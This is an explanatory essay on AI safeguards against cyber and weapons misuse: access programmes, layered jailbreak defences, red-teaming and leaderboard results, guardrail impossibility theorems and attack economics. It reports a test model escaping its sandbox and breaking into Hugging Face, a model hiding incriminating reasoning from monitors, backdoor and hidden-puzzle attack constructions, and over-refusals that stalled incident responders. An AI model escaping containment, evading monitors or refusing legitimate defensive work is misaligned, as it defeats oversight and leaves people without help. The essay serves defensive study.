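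OpenAI warned in April that customers on zero data retention might face limits on its more permissive models, especially if they used a model through another company's platform, because OpenAI could see less of who they were and why they were asking. Anthropic was stricter, and an early version of its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations on zero data retention were not eligible. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also required business customers to accept 30 days of retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic later planned to let them keep the data on their own servers instead.

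Developers have a good reason to want records of requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attack. A system that checks each request but keeps no record of it cannot detect the pattern.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning without showing its staff the prompts. OpenAI now generally requires it for zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber. If it works as described, a company can keep its prompts private and still have its use monitored. But the company has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the warning contains, and without the prompts, investigators have less evidence for deciding whether a warning is a false alarm.

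### Defenders who may be left out

A hospital with one security employee may need help more than a bank with 200, but it is less likely to have the time and paperwork to apply. An independent researcher can apply for Blue but not for Red. This difference matters more now because Blue does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so verified individuals get the same safeguards on them as everyone else.

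The criteria also leave OpenAI much discretion. In April the company wrote that it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not want to decide arbitrarily who could defend themselves. Its current rules let it consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and probably favours well-known organisations. In a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing verification and then losing access a day later without explanation, and another reported the same problem. These complaints do not show how common such errors are, but researchers who depend on the access need a way to get mistakes corrected.

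Defenders outside the United States have another problem, because the companies deciding on access are American and may follow their government's wishes. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that OpenAI previewed the model to a small vetted group in June 2026 at the US government's request. Foreign hospitals and power companies had no say in that decision. OpenAI does not restrict Daybreak to Americans, but a security team abroad might reasonably hesitate to depend on a tool that the US government could ask OpenAI to withhold.

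To include more defenders, OpenAI lets approved security companies use its models in the services they sell, so a small organisation can benefit without applying itself. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the US and abroad. The money will help a hospital that cannot afford the service, but it is not enough for one that fails the identity check or has nobody to use the model.

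### Refusals during an emergency

Guardrails that mistake defenders for attackers can also cause harm. In August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These refusals usually slow defenders down, and during a break-in, an intruder may use the extra time to steal more data.

*The safety penalty* (2026), by David Bianco of Cisco Talos, describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails deliberately removed when the model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based AI model to help investigate, but that model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download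 and run on their own computers. The switch delayed its response, although Bianco does not say by how long.

The request probably looked dangerous because investigating an attack involves handling the attacker's code and asking what it does, and an attacker might ask the same questions. Hugging Face had the skill to set up another model at short notice, but most organisations lack it.

Refusals slow down some attackers as well as defenders, so Bianco goes too far when he argues that attackers avoid this "safety penalty" entirely because they can choose a model that does not refuse them. In the logs his colleagues studied, one attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model to continue before switching to an unrestricted one. Another, a novice, had to argue with the model repeatedly to get it to repair a tool it had already built. A developer has to weigh how much refusals hinder each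 group. As open-weight models improve, the case for guardrails weakens, because attackers lose less by switching.

Verified access could have helped in a case like Hugging Face's, but only if the company had arranged it beforehand. An organisation has to fill in a form, pass the company check, wait for a decision and configure its accounts, which is too slow once an intruder is inside. Approved users can still meet refusals. Bianco therefore advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and to keep a fallback, such as an open-weight model on their own machines. A team that tests the fallback on old incidents will know before an emergency whether it is good enough.

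The incident also showed a limit of checking users. OpenAI was testing its own model, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong with the person in charge. The model went outside the limits of the test. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from their own misaligned behaviour as well as from misuse. It has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set. A customer with Red access therefore has to isolate and monitor the model it receives, as well as prove its identity to OpenAI.

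## How jailbreak defences work and how strong they are

Developers usually protect an AI model with several layers of defence. Suppose a user tries a jailbreak to learn how to purify a restricted chemical. The developer can stop the answer before the model starts writing or while it writes. If both fail, the developer can close the user's account before the next attempt.

### The layers a request meets

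Refusal training is part of the model. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a request, but it can be weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model protected only by refusal training, and 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Newer training works better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

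An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt. If its score passes a threshold, the user gets a refusal. The developer has to pay to run it on every request, including harmless ones, and it can miss a request whose harm becomes clear only in the answer.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. It can catch harmful text whatever the prompt looked like. But it has to run for the whole length of each answer, and a false alarm can leave an honest chemist with half an explanation. If it checks only the answer, it may also miss text that is harmful only in light of the question.

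Sharma and colleagues measured what each classifier added, using a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is far below 86%, probably because many of these attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

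A developer can also monitor a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a fragment of text), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. However, the paper's probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

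Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check it. The reasoning may reveal that the model is about to help with something forbidden, even if the answer is disguised. The check takes more compute when the reasoning is long, and it fails if the reasoning leaves out the important part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks by users.

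The last layer deals with the user's account. Staff and software look for patterns across many conversations, and the developer can then ban the user. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. This layer requires records and staff time, and an honest user wrongly marked as risky may be refused repeatedly. It also can't undo an attacker's first success or recognise a new attacker. Verified access instead relaxes the safeguards for users the developer has checked.

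Each added layer of defence can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop such work, including some tasks that do not seem related to cybersecurity.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid categories such as acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and permit others such as listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry.

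The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software varied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks generated new attacks.
4. The researchers added harmless conversations, so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like.

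They then trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. When a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Since the system can't take back a stop, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. The researchers therefore started training by scoring each estimate separately, which made learning stable, and gradually switched to scoring the highest estimate so far.

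### How the 2025 classifiers performed

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and told the participants how the system was built. Software compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail.

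The participants spent between 3,000 and 7,500 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports. Many successes also came from exploiting the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details.

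A programming error caused the apparent universal jailbreak in one report. The output classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the system could still send up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks, including kinds it had not used in training. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to below 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions than for other traffic. The cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

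These results come from different systems, although they are often quoted together. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused almost half of its users' requests. The other refused few requests but had been tested only against automated attacks.

### The 2026 successor

The older design did less well in later red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found four universal jailbreaks in a practical version, each taking 27 hours on average. Because this version used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, the output classifier did not have access to the user's request, and attackers could exploit this.

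The researchers first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they then split the work into two stages. In the final design, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500.

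At the second stage, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Suppose positive scores mean harmful, the threshold is zero, and an exchange gets a score of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so the answer continues. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two classifiers agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

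The probe was hard to train because two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph, although only one goes on to something dangerous. Each answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

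The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Red-teaming attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
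| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

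The evidence that the new design uses less compute is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. If it had been no more secure than the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty programme's participants may also not have been the strongest attackers. Against the two-stage design without a probe, they found no attack that got the model to answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

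### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

Anthropic ran or paid for these tests itself. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares models from four developers. FAR.AI's researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 forbidden requests in one of five domains.

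Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but none worked on the other two.

The researchers also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in each domain. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests each remaining attack on 95 more requests, 103 in all, to be reasonably sure it is reliable. Suppose each request costs five cents, one attack in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack and tries about 50 attacks, for a total of about $44. FAR.AI's full calculation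 also adjusts for successful attacks that are near-copies of one another.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
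| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The limit therefore depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and it can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger, or whether breaking them would cost $20,000 or $20 million.

All four models' defences held in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this by saying that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. Grok's developer had evidently improved its defences in biology in particular. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

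The most important limitation is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, because adaptive attacks cost too much to run on this scale. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an adaptive attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI therefore describes its standard as a minimum that a model can meet and still be insecure.

The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Nobody checked whether the models' answers were correct, and some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this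 loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it for protection.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the scoring software had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failed attempts as successes, so it probably undercounted jailbreaks. F5 Labs, part of a security vendor, also ranked Grok 4.5 lowest on its own leaderboard in August 2026.

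### How long expert attackers need

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts broke the first model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second model's took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. By the time of the report in December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

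Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and other comparisons show that results vary widely with the model and topic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AISI team, describes a model that took about five hours to break in biology but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The testers also improve with practice, so seven hours of their work in 2025 may represent a stronger attack than seven hours a year earlier.

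More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public red-teaming contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort the developer puts into safeguards. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent more than a year improving their layered defences by the time their models withstood attack.

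Open-weight models are much harder to defend. Anyone who downloads one can remove its refusal training for little money and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

### Results on the models of 2026

Claude Fable 5 was very hard to break in tests before its release in June 2026. A public bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. The programme found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, which worked only on simpler tasks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that both models resisted most of them. Fixed attempts to disguise a request almost always failed, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

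Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its good result applies to the repaired version. However, that version may block honest users' harmless prompts when its classifiers can't tell clearly enough that they are safe, according to SecurityBrief UK, which reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models.

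OpenAI's models also did worse against expert attackers than on FAR.AI's leaderboard. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip). UK AISI still found some in every round of testing up to the launch, and developed some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent. UK AISI's testers had extensive access to information that ordinary users lack, so an outsider would probably need longer.

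OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than any of its earlier frontier models. The company's fixed tests exaggerate the improvement because they use attacks designed to beat the older models. Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers, and these tests are more informative because the attackers differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training. Both kinds of test excluded the model's classifiers, so the complete system should be harder to break than the results suggest.

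A weak model can also improve quickly. An undated edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, although Grok 4.5 had come last in August.

### Why cost and time tell more than a pass or a fail

UK AISI broke the model in both of its biology tests, but one took about 40 times as long as the other. If it had reported only whether it could break each model, a developer would not have learned that the newer safeguards were better. A single mark for each model would also have hidden that Grok's safeguards were strong in biology and weak in chemistry.

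Whether a model passes also depends on how hard the testers try, so OpenAI sets the number of attacks in its adaptive tests. With 50 attacks, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Plotting the results for different numbers of attacks shows how quickly the protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

Estimates of the cost and time needed to find a jailbreak should describe the attacker, because UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. If the person who finds a jailbreak publishes it, then until the developer blocks it, the next attacker may need almost no time or money to use it. A buyer should therefore ask how quickly the developer fixes new jailbreaks.

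Even a good estimate of cost does not show how much harm a jailbreak could do. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed scale. Anthropic has since drafted one for cybersecurity, which runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how much capability an attacker gains and across how wide a range of tasks. On a scale like this, the two narrow jailbreaks from the bounty programme should score much lower than a universal one.

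## Whether a defence that can be beaten is worth having

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that no guardrail can stop every attack. People buy door locks even though skilled burglars can open most of them, and the value of a guardrail may likewise depend more on how hard it is to beat than on whether anyone can beat it.

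### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the agency's taxonomy of attacks, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The paper builds on a 1931 proof by the logician Kurt Gödel that any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

Vassilev uses a later version of Gödel's result that concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times. To print a million random letters, a program usually has to contain them all, so it is about as long as the text. Most long texts are like this, but beyond a certain length nobody can prove it of any particular text. The proof applies this fact to prompts:

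1. Take the set of prompts that a policy forbids. The set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompt *x* therefore has no program that short, and the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true.
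3. Suppose a checker, Vassilev's name for a guardrail that verifies proofs, could verify this statement for some *x*. A programmer could then write a search program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a pair, and prints *x*.
4. The search program is short. Only *n* varies, and writing down even *n* = 1 billion takes about 30 bits. A program shorter than *n* bits would therefore print *x*, which contradicts the statement.

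So no checker can verify the statement when *n* is large enough. This does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy.

The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. Suppose a guardrail blocks every prompt containing the word "anthrax", and someone sends "anthrax" followed by a million random letters. It may be impossible to prove that no short program prints this text, but the guardrail still blocks it. Vassilev takes *x* from the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof does not produce a prompt that gets through.

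A guardrail that blocks everything is also a counterexample, because nobody can evade it and the theorem still applies to it. A valid argument would therefore have to assume that the guardrail is more than slightly useful. A bank's chatbot that accepts only ten approved questions has some use, and nobody can jailbreak it by typing an eleventh. The argument would have to assume that the guardrail accepts most of what honest people ask in their own words, and then show that any such guardrail also lets through at least one harmful prompt.

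Real models accept prompts of limited length, so Vassilev adds a second version of the theorem for them. Its proof includes the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt. In that case, the statement about program length is false and the checker correctly leaves it unverified. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

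This case is normal when the guardrail is a large model. The proof works only if *n* is larger than the search program, which has to contain the whole guardrail. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, takes up roughly 32 million bits. A program can print that prompt by containing it, so the prompt's complexity can't be much more than 32 million bits, which is too low for the proof to apply.

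Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, restates the argument more carefully but makes a similar leap. Hasan shows that, for large *n*, a fixed proof system cannot prove both that an AI system's action complies with a policy and that the action's record has a complexity above *n*. Hasan infers that some compliant actions must go uncertified. But the proof system may still be able to prove compliance alone. A self-driving car's computer could prove from the car's speed and distance that it will stop in time, even if random noise in the camera image makes it impossible to prove how complex the record is. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each action, which works only if such proofs exist.

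An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023), uses a result that does concern what a text means. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore cannot sort everything a model might write into malware and harmless software without error. Blocking everything would still misclassify the harmless programs. But a cautious filter could block all malware if it also blocked some harmless software. *LLM Censorship* also concedes that Rice's theorem is about idealised machines and does not strictly apply to real computers.

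### A limit that rests on cryptography

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) include the premise that Vassilev leaves out, which is that a filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability. They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects, since a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. They prove that there are models no such filter can protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of malicious prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones.

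The main proof depends on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, and using more computers does not make solving it faster. In one kind, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

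For example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares 2 ten times modulo 77, which raises it to the power 1,024, and gets 16. The creator can subtract multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from that power, which leaves 4, and 2^4 is also 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large for the solver to factor, and *t* is large enough to keep a computer busy for as long as the creator likes.

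In the proof, a malicious user encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who solves a puzzle can read it, then hides the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues' imaginary model looks for such a puzzle, takes the time to solve it, and obeys the request. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell that the prompt contains one.

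The proof shows that such a model could exist, but ordinary models do not search their prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft from Ethereum contracts, evidently the one from The DAO.

Two of their other results rely on weaker assumptions and also cover slower, more powerful filters. In these, the model cooperates with the malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key. A model could do this if somebody had secretly trained it to respond to a hidden signal, much as Thompson's compiler accepted a password that only he knew. A buyer worried about this needs to know who trained the model, because a filter on its prompts may never detect the signal.

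A hidden request can still lead to an openly harmful answer, which an output filter could catch, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any model, they construct a second model and a new measure of harm, and show that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that some prompts and results that were benign under the original measure are classed as harmful in this construction.

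The theorem about outputs matters most when nobody can judge an answer by reading it. For example, Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. But a recipe for a nerve agent has to be understandable to the person who wants to follow it, so a filter can look for the same information, though it may have to decode the text first. Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

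Lecture notes from MIT (2026) summarise the main result as saying that alignment by input filtering *alone* is impossible when the filter uses much less computation than the model. Anthropic and OpenAI do not rely on input filtering alone. Refusal training changes the model itself, and a linear probe reads its activations, which a filter outside the model cannot do. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. If so, a model's developer is better placed to defend it than a company selling a separate filter.

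### What repeated attempts cost an attacker

Vassilev's practical advice is more modest than his theorem. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous guardrail updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants finding new attacks to take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice even if the theorem does not support it, and a simple model shows what determines the resources needed.

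Suppose each attempted jailbreak succeeds with probability *p*. After a failed attempt, the developer bans the account with probability *d*. An attempt can therefore end in success, with probability *p*, or in a ban, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise the attacker is back at the start and can try again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (*p* = 0.001) and one failure in 100 leads to a ban (*d* = 0.01), *S* is about 9%. Without bans, *d* is zero and *S* is 100%, because an attacker who can keep trying forever will eventually succeed.

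A banned attacker may open another account. With *k* accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *S*)^*k*, or about 61% for ten accounts.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

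The last two rows are almost the same, so a developer can gain about as much by noticing attackers ten times as often as by making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed.

Bans make an attacker pay for more accounts, about 11 on average when *d* is 0.01, but do not change the number of attempts needed, which averages 1,000 when *p* is 0.001. If each attempt costs five cents, 1,000 attempts cost $50. If a new account costs $1, the attacker spends about $61 in total. With the same classifier but accounts that cost $500, the total is about $5,500.

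A test that measures only how often attempts succeed would miss this difference. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that current evaluations mostly look at safeguards on the model itself and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also recommends reporting on each major way a model is offered, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An attacker will look for the platform where accounts are cheapest and bans are rarest.

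The model doesn't account for attackers who learn from failure. If the chance of success per attempt doubled with each new account, starting from 0.1%, five accounts would give about an 89% chance instead of 38%. But many attempts are near-copies that fail for the same reason, so 1,000 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. A developer may also recognise a banned attacker's next account by its payment details or prompts.

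More frequent bans also affect honest users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, about the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 design refused ordinary traffic, and one flag in 100 leads to a ban. Among a million honest customers who each send 1,000 requests a month, the developer would wrongly ban about 5,000, or 0.5%, each month. If one flag in ten led to a ban, the number would be nearly 50,000. Warnings and temporary suspensions can reduce this harm, but they give attackers more attempts.

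### From wasted time to prevented harm

Making an attack harder or more expensive matters to the public only if it prevents harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate whether it does. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns novices who want to cause large-scale harm and have less than $30,000 to spend.

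The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each tester takes. Actual bans would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A separate team estimates how long replacing an account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

Next, the developer estimates how the extra time would affect real attackers. Suppose 200 answers from an unprotected model would give a novice a 10% chance of causing the harm. If the novice can use ten answers a day, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those 200 requests adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance after 80 days.

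Few people may be willing to work for that long. Suppose 20 people a year start such a project, and 40% of them would keep going for the 20 days it takes to get 200 answers from the unprotected model, but only 5% for the 80 days it takes with the protected one. If a tenth of those who reach the 200th answer succeed, the unprotected model leads to 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 successful attacks a year, and the protected one to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1. The safeguards would prevent seven in eight of these attacks, even though anyone who spent 80 days could beat them.

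Clymer and colleagues calculate this for every length of time an attacker might invest, then multiply by the damage a successful attack would do. They also subtract the harm that would occur even if the developer released no AI model. They call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain parameters. The hardest figure to estimate is probably how long attackers would persist, because people planning mass murder can rarely be surveyed, and for this they rely on expert judgement.

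### When the contest favours defenders

Fast repair helps defenders because it limits how long a jailbreak lasts. Suppose a project takes 60 days and the developer repairs each jailbreak after ten days. The attacker then needs six jailbreaks in a row. If each costs $5,500 to find, the total is $33,000, more than Clymer and colleagues' novice can spend. But if accounts cost only $1 each, six jailbreaks cost about $370, and repair would have to be much faster to make a difference.

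Clymer and colleagues imagined a developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. They simulated what would happen if someone suddenly released a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who responded within a month would have been in time. The delay arose because novices needed time to make use of the jailbreak.

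Schulhoff doubts that such repairs last. He writes that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", and gives the example of Perplexity's AI browser, where a prompt injection flaw remained after the company said it had fixed it. Blocking one prompt may leave a slightly different one working. Repair therefore helps most when the developer can block a whole family of attacks at once, so that finding the next jailbreak takes about as much work as finding the last.

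Developers also need to be able to see the attempts, as they can when people use a model through the developer's own service, where every failure leaves a record. A reader commenting on Schulhoff's article compared jailbreaking to deceiving a person, who may catch on after about three failed tries. A developer who reviews an account's whole history has a similar chance of catching on.

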